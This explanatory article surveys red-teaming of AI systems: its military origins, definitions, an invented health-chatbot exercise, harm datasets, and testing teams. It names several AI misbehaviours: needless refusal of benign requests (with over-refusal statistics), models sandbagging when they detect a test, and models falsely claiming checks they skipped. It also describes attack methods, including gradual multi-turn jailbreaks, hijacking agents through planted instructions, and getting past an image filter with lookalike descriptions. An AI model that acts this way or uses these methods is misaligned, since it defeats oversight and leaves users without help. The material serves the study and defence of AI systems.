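# Red-teaming of AI systems: how it works, and the case that it acts as gatekeeping

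## What red-teaming an AI system means

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it fail, as an opponent or determined critic would, so that its developers learn where it is weak. Most of the systems tested are large language models or products built on them, especially chatbots. A large language model is a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and responds to written requests (prompts). A red-teamer might try to get a chatbot to write hate speech, leak private data or recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. If the attempt works, the developer can fix the weakness, restrict the product, or accept the risk and release it anyway.

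Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that the public knows very little about how red-teaming is done, although developers present it as proof that they act responsibly and regulators have come to rely on it. Two criticisms of the practice need testing. The first is that treating the tester as an adversary narrows what anyone finds. The second is that developers have turned red-teaming into gatekeeping, where one party controls who may test, what counts as a finding and what may become public.

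### From war games to computer networks

Accounts of the name "red team" differ. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, told The Parallax (*Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*) that the term dates from the 1960s and comes from the Soviet Red Army. Both may be right, since the colour could be older than the phrase. The modern practice took shape during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

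Red teams in those years challenged a plan, a weapon or an assumption. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the Pentagon, used the term for surrogate enemies, devil's advocates and independent advisory boards that an organisation set up to challenge its own thinking. One of the longest-lived was a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. Its members could see the details of the submarine programme, were free to criticise it, and answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management.

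Military red teams mostly kept their findings in-house. The Board listed leaks to outsiders among the typical causes of failure, because they made decision-makers lose confidence in the team. It also listed the opposite danger, that the bureaucracy "captures" the team. The defenders generally knew about the exercise, and the Board recommended close contact between the red and blue teams so that the blue team would learn from it. Some red teams in the missile defence programme, however, had hardly any contact with the people whose system they were trying to beat.

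The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, with teams that assessed classified systems. The target became a working organisation, including the staff who guard it, and surprise mattered much more. The best-known early case is Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise of June 1997. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs it from declassified documents. An NSA team playing North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces broke into Defense Department networks using off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. One of its officers said afterwards that the team had the defenders "on the run" by the third day and had used only about 30% of what it could have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1997) called the exercise "no-notice" in a message to participants, which suggests that the defenders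 had no advance warning, though the message told its recipients that an exercise was under way. The government kept most of the details classified for about two decades. The results led to a joint command for network defence in December 1998, a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

Surprise matters because a cybersecurity red team tests people as well as machines. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a red team as a group that emulates an attacker against an organisation's "security posture" and shows what works for the defenders "in an operational environment". A warning spoils such a test. Zenko told The Parallax that some organisations installed new intrusion monitors or sent staff urgent notices about phishing just before the testers arrived. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* discussion, he described an unannounced test in which government testers tried to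 smuggle fake guns and explosives through screening at six US airports and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts.

### From networks to language models

Researchers proposed red-team exercises for AI before chatbots became popular. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended them for AI-assisted hacking and for adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs crafted to fool a model. It also raised the question of whether such exercises could find most of the serious vulnerabilities or whether there were too many places to attack. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Red-teaming drew wider attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, attacked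 eight language models in a competition that the White House co-hosted. Their tasks included getting a model to reveal a fake credit card number and to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem.

Safeguards are any measures developers use to prevent harmful outputs, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account controls. An output is harmful here if it breaks the rules the tester is working to, whether or not it hurts anyone. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should have blocked, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Jailbreaks often consist of ordinary language, as Jessica Ji of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained in October 2023, so people can look for them without breaking into a computer or having access to a model's inner workings.

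The target had therefore moved again, from an organisation and its staff to a model's answers, and the range of harms had widened. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that cybersecurity teams mainly worry about damage to the organisation under attack, such as lost money or reputation, whereas AI red teams also look for damage to users and society. Secrecy also came to vary between exercises. DEF CON was a public event, but much testing before a release takes place under confidentiality agreements.

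Whether the defenders know about the exercise is a harder question to apply to AI systems. Usually no blue team responds during the attack, because the safeguards are already in place, and the developer has often commissioned the test. But a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester may then need to hide the exercise from the model even though everyone at the company knows about it.

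Sinha and colleagues also drew on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which cybersecurity testers agree terms with the system's owner, or reported scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities before attacking. No cybersecurity paper described an attack on an AI component. Papers often omit details, so the review cannot show that AI teams skip these stages in practice, but it suggests that the two communities had borrowed little from each other beyond the name. Majumdar and colleagues go further and argue that red-teaming lost its critical purpose when it was adapted to AI.

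### The definition in Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI systems, often "in a controlled environment" and "in collaboration with developers of AI". Dedicated teams most often do the work, using adversarial methods to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

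Parts of the Order's definition resemble the definition of a red team exercise in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The earlier definition does not mention a controlled environment or collaboration with developers, and its red teams try to adopt an attacker's mindset as well as methods. It also covers flaws "in a plan, organization, or technical system", while the Order's definition covers only the system. A team that questioned a company's decision to build a product, or how it staffed its safety work, would therefore fall outside the Order's definition.

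Security specialists noticed the controlled environment and the collaboration in the Order's version of red-teaming. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, by a developer who built testing tools at the company Giskard, concludes that this version is "closer to a pentest", or penetration test. In its comparison, penetration testers look for vulnerabilities within an agreed scope, usually with the defenders aware and cooperating. A red team may combine hacking with physical intrusion and deception, often unannounced, because it also tests whether anyone detects the attack and responds. The developer does not mind the borrowed term, and objects only when people run a stock list of prompts against a model and call it red-teaming.

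Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought the definition was too broad because it did not require an adversarial approach and could include penetration tests, automated scans and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). They also found that the Order hardly discussed independent researchers. Ji reported that some experts see prompting a chatbot as more like stress-testing software than traditional red-teaming in cybersecurity.

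The comparison with a penetration test seems fair on notice and consent. It fits the work itself less well, since a penetration tester looks for a way into a computer system and an AI red-teamer mostly looks for a bad answer. Because it included the word "often", the definition allowed for unannounced tests by outsiders, but the normal case it described was a test that the developer knows about and helps to run.

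The Trump administration has since rescinded the Order. A new order from June 2026 relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

### How red-teaming differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Its great advantage is that anyone can rerun it to compare models, but the prompts do not change in response to what the model does. In red-teaming, the tester usually reads an answer, forms an idea about why the safeguard held, and tries something else. The two approaches can overlap. A later CSET survey of 23 red-teaming resources and related tools found some that work like benchmarks, sending ready-made attacks through a fixed process, and others that leave testers to supply their own data and design.

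Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, whether or not the released product would do it. Testers may therefore use a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines auditing, by contrast, as a structured check of an organisation's past or present behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. An auditor might check whether a company did the red-teaming it claims.

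OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) also lists red-teaming separately from independent evaluations, reviews of the company's methods, and probing by subject-matter experts. The experts who probed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 tried their own biology scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert. Because such a model doesn't refuse requests, the experts had no refusals to get around. Red-teaming, by contrast, "aims to stress test specific safeguards" and supplies data for building later evaluations.

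That is a narrower use than the Order's, which included limitations and risks of misuse and so would probably have covered the biology experts. One company can call "probing" what another calls "red-teaming". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and concluded that the term may be useful as a "big-tent idea", but that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre. To interpret a claim that a model "has undergone red-teaming", a reader needs to know what the testers did.

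### An invented exercise: a health-advice chatbot

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. The example and all its numbers are made up.

The company first sets the scope of the exercise. It writes a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, why, and with what skill, access and resources. It settles on two kinds of people: worried users with no medical training, who mean no harm but may act on bad advice, and users who want help hurting themselves and will push against a refusal. It then writes rules for the chatbot, which must not recommend more than the maximum dose on a medicine's label, tell someone with signs of an emergency to wait, or encourage self-harm. The company leaves theft of patient records to its security department, so nobody on the red team will look for it.

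The company then gives eight testers, two of them pharmacists, access to the same chat window that customers will use. It could have given them more access, for example to a version without filters, which would help them tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter that caught an unsafe one.

The testers then make 400 attacks, each in a separate conversation. In 350 of them, the tester makes the risky request in a single message, sometimes plainly and sometimes under a pretext. In the other 50, the tester starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden advice over many turns, to test whether the safeguards consider the whole conversation or only the latest message.

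A person or another model then decides whether each output counts as harmful. Here the pharmacists read all 400 conversations and find 36 harmful outputs. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful output, is 36 ÷ 400, or 9%. The company also tries a model as judge, which flags 52 of the same 400 conversations, a rate of 13%. Of the 36 harmful outputs the pharmacists found, 30 came from the 50 slow conversations, a rate of 60%, and only 6 came from the other 350, a rate below 2%. If the team had made more single-message attempts and fewer slow ones, the overall rate would have been lower with no change in the chatbot.

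The team's report describes each type of failure, how serious it is, who it could harm and how to reproduce it. Managers, engineers and lawyers read the full version. The public may see only a few paragraphs in the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. If those paragraphs give the 9% and leave out the 60%, readers will miss the main finding.

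In the last step, the engineers repair the chatbot by retraining the model on long conversations and adding a filter that checks the whole exchange. The testers repeat the 50 slow conversations and now get 4 harmful outputs instead of 30. They also ask the chatbot 100 ordinary questions about medicines, because a stricter safeguard can block people who need a plain answer. It refused 2 of them before the repair and now refuses 11. Software engineers can often remove a security flaw with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues note. The company has to decide whether 4 in 50 is low enough to release the chatbot.

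## Deciding which harmful outputs to look for

The company with the health-advice chatbot chose three kinds of harmful output to test for and left patient records to its security department. Testers normally make this choice early. A beginners' guide published by Indicator, written by someone who built a red team at Google, lists "Define your harms" as the first of six steps, before anyone writes a prompt.

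Which harmful outputs to look for depends on who is testing and why. A company that sells a chatbot may worry mostly about false answers or content that regulators ban, while an organisation concerned with national security looks for outputs that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as with biological weapons. According to CSET (2025), which drew this contrast after a workshop with academics, officials and companies, developers predict how their model might affect the world, then pick testers and scenarios to match. If they fail to foresee a type of harm, probably nobody will test for it.

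### From a worry to a test prompt

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built HarmBench, a public collection of 510 requests that a model should refuse, because they worried that people would use language models maliciously, for instance to write malware. To decide what to include, they collected the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and had GPT-4 condense them into one summary. Several of them then wrote requests by hand, using the summary as a guide. They sorted the requests into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and "general harm". An attack method then turns each request into test prompts.

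An acceptable use policy mainly lists what customers must not do. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice in good faith hasn't broken any of these rules, so a search that starts from these policies will tend to miss the harm to that person. Merging four companies' policies also hides any differences between them.

Turning a policy into a category removes more detail. A policy can have conditions, such as allowing a chatbot to explain what a drug does but not how to make it. A heading like "chemical and biological weapons or drugs" omits these conditions.

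Turning categories into requests narrows the search again. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues removed requests that many people might make for good reasons, such as writing encryption functions, which both security developers and ransomware authors need. This makes a failure easier to recognise, since hardly anyone should want the model to comply with the remaining requests, but it removes the cases that are hardest for a developer to decide. Most requests in earlier collections were short and came without background. HarmBench includes 100 text requests with supporting material, such as a profile of the person a message should persuade, and Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks succeeded considerably more often on these. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), HarmBench and an older collection, AdvBench, rely too heavily on overtly sinister words to resemble real misuse.

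For some products, CSET suggests trying the opposite approach, which is to write a short list of what the model may do and test where that boundary lies. This would suit the health-advice chatbot better than a general assistant, which has too many permitted uses to list.

### The main classes of target

Dangerous knowledge includes how to make weapons, produce drugs or break into computers. Testers need to know how much the model adds to what a person could already find. One of HarmBench's creators searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of several collections, and found them for half of the AdvBench sample but for none of the HarmBench requests that came with supporting material. Even an answer that a search wouldn't find may be of little use to someone without the skill to apply it. Judging whether technical instructions are accurate can also take a specialist.

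Abusive or discriminatory content includes slurs, threats and harassment, which are fairly easy to recognise. It also includes bias that shows only when someone compares answers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. A tester who only tries to provoke insults would miss this bias.

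Privacy leaks can come from a model's training text, from documents that a user or company gives it, or from the hidden instructions that configure a product. Indicator's guide leaves out privacy and security because testing for them takes different skills and tools. That is sensible as long as someone else does that testing.

An answer that would not trouble most adults may hurt vulnerable users, such as children, older people and people in a mental health crisis. Nobody in the conversation has to be malicious, and the harm may build up over weeks of friendly chat even if no single message is alarming.

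A newer target is the hijacking of agents, which are models that can act, for example by sending email, running code or buying something. An attacker can turn an agent against its user by planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. The harmful output is then an action, and the user's request may have been innocent. CSET points out that most exercises test a single model in isolation, which cannot reveal failures that arise when the model exchanges data with other services. Agent testing also covers older targets. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing framework with several layers, one of which runs about 7,000 harmful prompts from sixteen datasets. That layer mostly tests for harms found in a chatbot's answers, such as bias, toxicity, misinformation and leaks of personal data.

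The last class is deceptive behaviour by the model itself. A model might claim to have run a check it skipped, hide a mistake, or deliberately perform badly on a test. No user has asked for anything forbidden, so a list of forbidden requests helps little. The tester has to set up a situation in which the model could gain from deceiving someone, then compare what it did with what it reported.

### How four test sets define harm

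Many testers take their targets from public datasets. Four of the best known have quite different ideas of what harm is.

| Test set | Size in the original paper | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 44,000 comparisons of answers for harmlessness, and 118,000 for helpfulness | Whichever of two answers a crowdworker thinks is more harmful |
| AdvBench (2023) | 500 harmful passages and 500 harmful requests | Content that most safety-trained models already try to avoid |
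| BeaverTails (2023) | 30,207 question-answer pairs at first; later 99,734 unique pairs with 333,963 annotations | An answer that, read with its question, poses a risk in any of 14 categories |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 requests, 110 of them with images | Acts that break laws or norms and that most reasonable people would not want from a public model |

These sizes are easy to confuse. In their comparison, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list HarmBench as having about 2,400 test cases, count only the first release of BeaverTails, and list HH-RLHF as having about 38,000 comparisons. The last figure looks like the size of a companion dataset of 38,961 attacks, most of them whole conversations.

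Anthropic released the HH-RLHF dataset to train models to be helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, and at each turn they picked the worse of two. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that Anthropic largely let them follow their own intuitions, hoping for variety and the "wisdom of the crowd". Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, who describe the companion dataset in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), also declined to define "harmful" because they considered it complex and subjective. About 50 of their 324 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

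*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the HH-RLHF dataset and found that some crowdworkers had asked about violent crime and others about farts or alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity labels, so these conversations count equally. The auditors also read about 4,200 answers that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two, and judged 43.7% of them harmful. Crowdworkers had chosen these answers because the alternatives were worse.

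*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, explicitly sets aside the question of what a model should be allowed to write. AdvBench uses content that models already tend to refuse and measures whether an attack can get them to produce it. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, but it is circular as a guide to what testers should look for, because it can't include a harm that developers have overlooked.

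In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge each question together with its answer, so a hostile question with a responsible answer can count as safe. They report that annotators agreed about 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe. Many of the questions came from conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had collected, but Ji, Liu and colleagues kept only the first question of each conversation, so they lost any attack that depended on a gradual approach.

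The categories differ as well. Unlike HarmBench, BeaverTails has headings for politics, adult content, self-harm and animal abuse, but it lacks HarmBench's heading for copyright. An eleven-category list in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) adds expert advice and government decision making. Neither BeaverTails nor HarmBench has a heading for hijacked agents or for models that deceive their own users, so a developer who finds few failures on both has learned nothing about those two classes.

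### What dataset makers said about their choices

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied how people make and use red-teaming datasets, and presented the results at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. They searched public repositories for these datasets and for red-teaming papers, and identified 107 suitable people. They invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads, stars and citations. Twenty-two accepted, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Twelve of the participants had created datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All had a background in computer science, and fifteen were PhD students.

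Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They focused on the attack success rate, covering as much of the space as possible, and finding attacks that differed by more than a few words. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, such as hate speech or contradictions in a dialogue. That approach starts with examples that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, and measures how well a system matches the labels. The search approach makes it easier to find something unexpected, but the tester still needs a rule for recognising a harmful output.

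People who reused data usually inherited that rule. One participant chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, so the results could be compared fairly. Others had few datasets to choose from at the time. People still used some judgment when reusing data. One participant took mostly requests for illegal advice, considering them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. A third found that many of the harmful requests in BeaverTails were rewordings of the same few acts.

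Those who created datasets had more freedom. One team working on social stigmas collected examples from people and papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Four participants collected conversations between people and models through competitions, organised sessions or online communities. One set 22 risk categories in advance, while another sorted the conversations into six categories afterwards. Setting categories in advance makes results easier to compare, while sorting afterwards leaves room for unexpected harms but depends more on the researcher's interpretation.

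The researchers concluded that red-teaming tends to overlook where and for what people will use a model, long conversations, and differences between users. Participants often chose data for its size, availability or standing among other researchers, and gave less thought to whether it fitted a real product. Nineteen participants worked only with single messages, and three worked with longer exchanges. The researchers cite a separate study that found some models 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. Participants mostly assessed risk for people in general, without asking how it might differ for a teenager or an older person. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although several said such experts would help.

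The figure on single messages is the firmest part of this finding because it is a count, and the paper gives no comparable count of participants who neglected context or particular users. Only three participants came from industry, and the recruitment excluded work on images, code and security exploits, so the study describes public research on text much better than testing inside companies. Still, companies and researchers use these public datasets, so the omissions carry over into their work. Convenience could explain much of this, since single messages are easy to run and a familiar dataset makes a paper easier to compare with others, though some critics blame the adversarial outlook itself.

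### One answer under two policies

Several participants could not say whether an output was harmful even after reading it. Two were unsure whether a model violates copyright by supplying Ed Sheeran's lyrics. Another did not know how to treat prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research.

Suppose a developer supplies the same chatbot to a health information service for adults in a country where cannabis is legal and to a homework app for children. A user asks how long a cannabis edible takes to work, and the chatbot answers that it can take two hours or more, so nobody should eat a second one before then. The health service's policy allows safety information about legal drugs, but the homework app's policy forbids any advice about using drugs, so the same answer is acceptable on the first product and harmful on the second.

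The red team now sends the same 200 prompts to both products and gets the same answers. Six answers break both policies. Another 20 are cannabis answers like the one above, which break only the homework app's policy. The attack success rate is therefore 6 ÷ 200, or 3%, for the health service and 26 ÷ 200, or 13%, for the homework app, though both use the same model. The public test sets would not settle whether the cannabis answer is harmful. Annotators for BeaverTails would have to decide whether it raises or lowers the risk of drug abuse, and HarmBench's creators would probably have excluded the question because most people who ask it have innocent reasons.

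The developer then retrains the chatbot to refuse every question about cannabis. The homework app's rate falls from 13% to 3%. The health service's rate stays at 3%, so its report shows no change, but its adult users can no longer get a useful safety warning.

### Needless refusals

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a request that sounds harmful but is benign. A search for harmful outputs cannot detect this failure because it counts every refusal as a success for the safeguards, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

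Ganguli and colleagues saw the problem early, when they compared several ways of making a model safer. In the method that best resisted attack at every model size, the system wrote sixteen answers and kept the two that another model rated least harmful. But these systems tended to be harmless by being evasive. HH-RLHF has the same weakness. Of the preferred answers that Chehbouni and colleagues read, 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to respond properly, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained helpfully why the subject was harmful. A model trained on such examples may learn that useless answers are safe. Anthropic soon changed its instructions, and for *Constitutional AI* (2022) it told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless answers over evasive ones.

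Needless refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF than in the helpfulness part, where "American" and "young" were overrepresented. They trained three small, older models on versions of the dataset and found that this could lead to different rates of needless refusal for different demographic groups. A model may learn to associate a group's name with harm. Red-teamers looking for hate speech could see the resulting refusals as a success, while people from that group can't get the chatbot to answer ordinary questions about their lives.

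To find needless refusals, testers need a second set of prompts that look risky but deserve an answer. Several such sets exist for text, but current models refuse few of the prompts in the older ones. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six commercial models in August 2026, and describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, so they are now of little use for comparing models.

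Models that take spoken input did much worse on a separate test, *AOR-Bench* (2026), which measured how often they refused benign requests that sounded harmful. Average refusal rates were 66.2% for Gemini-2.5, 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. The prompts and models differ from Jordan's, so the gap can't be attributed to speech alone. Every model refused less when it also received a written description of the background, which suggests that some refusals came from missing context. The benchmark also gave each model a combined score for avoiding needless refusals while still refusing harmful requests. Three models averaged below 50, and six more scored between 50 and 60.

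## Who does the testing

The company with the health-advice chatbot included two pharmacists among its eight testers because they can recognise a dangerous dose. Real developers turn to their own staff, outside experts, paid crowds, government institutes and public contests, and may use several of these for one model. What testers find depends on what they know and how much of the system they can reach. Whether anyone should trust the results also depends on who chose and paid the testers.

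### In-house teams

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. At first, the team mostly looked for ordinary security flaws and inputs that fooled older kinds of machine-learning models. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) review more than 80 operations that the team had carried out by October 2024, covering over 100 generative AI products.

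The team starts with the damage a product could do and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. For each attack, it records whom the testers were imitating, what they did, which weakness they used and what could happen as a result. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helps define the harms, and other teams run the safety benchmarks. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. When there were too many products to test by hand, the team built PyRIT, a freely available program that can generate attacks, run them and score the answers.

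Salaried staff can start early and examine the whole product, including the ordinary software around the model. In one operation, Microsoft's team found a flaw that a tester who only read the model's answers would have missed. A video-processing service relied on an outdated component, which might have let an attacker reach internal systems. The engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

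The team also imitates people who mean no harm. Its testers posed to a chatbot as users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or spoke of self-harm. To check an image generator for gender bias, they described people in everyday scenes without giving their gender, generated 50 images from each description, and noted the gender of the people shown. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

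The team needed specialists to judge content in fields where neither its own members nor a model could tell how dangerous an answer was. Its language coverage was also limited. The team tested the Phi-3.5 family of models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. But all four languages have plenty of text online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want more work on languages that have less.

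The paper describes five cases in detail but gives no count of how many findings the product teams fixed. It is therefore better evidence of what an in-house team can look for than of how much safer the products became.

### Pressure inside the organisation

A team that publishes under its employer's name is unlikely to write about its disputes with management. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li heard about such disputes from 17 people who did red-teaming or closely related work in China. They included company employees, outsourced testers, university researchers and an outside expert on a government project. More than half had less than a year's experience.

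Timing caused much of the trouble. Eleven participants said red-teaming started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw can be expensive and delay the release. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors, and the defenders had no way to repair the weakness. Leaders at first thought the team's fabricated disaster reports might be good publicity, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop attacking.

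Red teams also tended to have fewer and more junior people than the defenders. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team had only four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small, but participants reported sizes from 4 to 50, so there is better evidence that red teams were outnumbered and less senior than that they were always small.

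Managers and regulators often chose the targets. At a social media company, four testers each monitored part of a keyword list and discussed only the keywords. The outside expert, who was testing a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such testing mainly shows whether a product follows a rule. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least".

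Working closely with developers can also narrow what red-teamers look for. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how a model was trained look for bugs that follow from the training, and so try attacks the developers have already defended against. The outside expert's manager told testers to skip any attack already described online, assuming engineers had fixed it, so the testers would have missed any published attack that still worked.

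This affected whether colleagues saw the work as legitimate. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Junior testers found it especially hard to get anyone to act on their findings, and several participants described the strain of looking at harmful material with little support. University researchers said they took findings directly to regulators, something company testers largely avoided.

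Ren and colleagues recruited participants online and by referral, so the study can't show how common these pressures are. Chinese rules on content may also explain some of the reliance on keyword lists. But the Defense Science Board's 2003 warning that a bureaucracy can "capture" its red team suggests that the basic problem is neither new nor unique to China.

### Contracted experts

Outside experts bring knowledge that a developer's staff lack, and their careers depend less on the product. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, by Lama Ahmad and three colleagues at OpenAI, explains how the company uses them. When choosing testers, OpenAI may consider their profession, education, age, gender, location and languages. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator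 DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias.

OpenAI's staff generally choose the first areas to test, because they know how the model was developed and have seen the early results. External testers can then refine or widen the list. Some receive open-ended instructions, while others get a fixed subject, a threat model and a required format for reporting their findings.

Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

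- An early model without safeguards can reveal new abilities, but it is harder to use and behaves differently from the product that customers will get.
- An early model with some safeguards lets testers see whether it refuses, though it still isn't the finished product.
- A nearly finished system also has safeguards outside the model, but it may lack the monitoring and account controls that OpenAI will use after release.
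- The released product is the most realistic target, but by then customers are already using it.

External testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Open-ended testing can find problems like this, which a list of forbidden requests would probably not have included. External testers of an earlier DALL-E system got around its block on sexual images by describing harmless things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguard before release.

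Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair compensation but give no rates. They also point out that testers often have their own research or business interests, and that seeing a model early could give them an unfair advantage. Access can therefore be a reward, and an expert who values it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is plausible for someone with a secure job elsewhere, but OpenAI still picks the experts and decides what to do with their findings. After a campaign, its staff work out which examples existing policies cover and whether those examples violate them. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and that red-teaming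 needs safety thresholds set by someone outside the company. The experts' contracts determine what they can tell the public.

Subject experts also may not know how people will use a chatbot. In the study by Ren and colleagues, psychologists advised a company on a therapy chatbot. Their questionnaires worked well in a clinic, but chatbot users often found them confusing or unsatisfying. The company had to shorten the questionnaires because users grew impatient.

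An organisation that uses AI can also recruit experts. *Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (2025) describes a two-hour event that the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute held in November 2024. The institute invited 42 people with expertise in areas such as generative AI, hacking and medical informatics, and split them into four mixed teams that tried to extract copyrighted material, including passages from novels. The institute chose the testers and the target, although some testers came from technology companies, including Microsoft.

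Microsoft concluded that no internal team could supply all the languages, regional knowledge and technical specialities it needed. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance, which has two parts, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. One funds 18 university laboratories on six continents to do their own research into AI safety and security. The other is a network of specialists, for example in a particular language or type of attack, who can join red-teaming directly.

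Microsoft gives the university money as unrestricted gifts, with no ties to a product or a required result. NYU (2026) reported receiving $25,000 for a group that studies the longer-term effects of deploying highly capable AI. Pistorius (2026) reported that the University of Washington received the same amount for Emily Tseng's Sociotechnical Safety Lab. If all 18 gifts were that size, they totaled $450,000. In the United States, $25,000 would pay a researcher for only part of a year, though it would cover more time in some other countries.

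A laboratory can belong to the alliance without having tested a Microsoft product. Researchers who receive the gifts are free to study something else, and the announcement doesn't specify what access they will get to Microsoft's models. The specialist network is closer to contracted red-teaming.

### Paid crowds

A developer that needs many attacks can pay people without special expertise to write them. The developer or its contractor usually recruits the workers, gives them a chat window and instructions, and pays for their time or output. Anthropic collected the attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset this way, and a small share of the workers wrote most of them. A crowd can therefore be much less varied than its size suggests.

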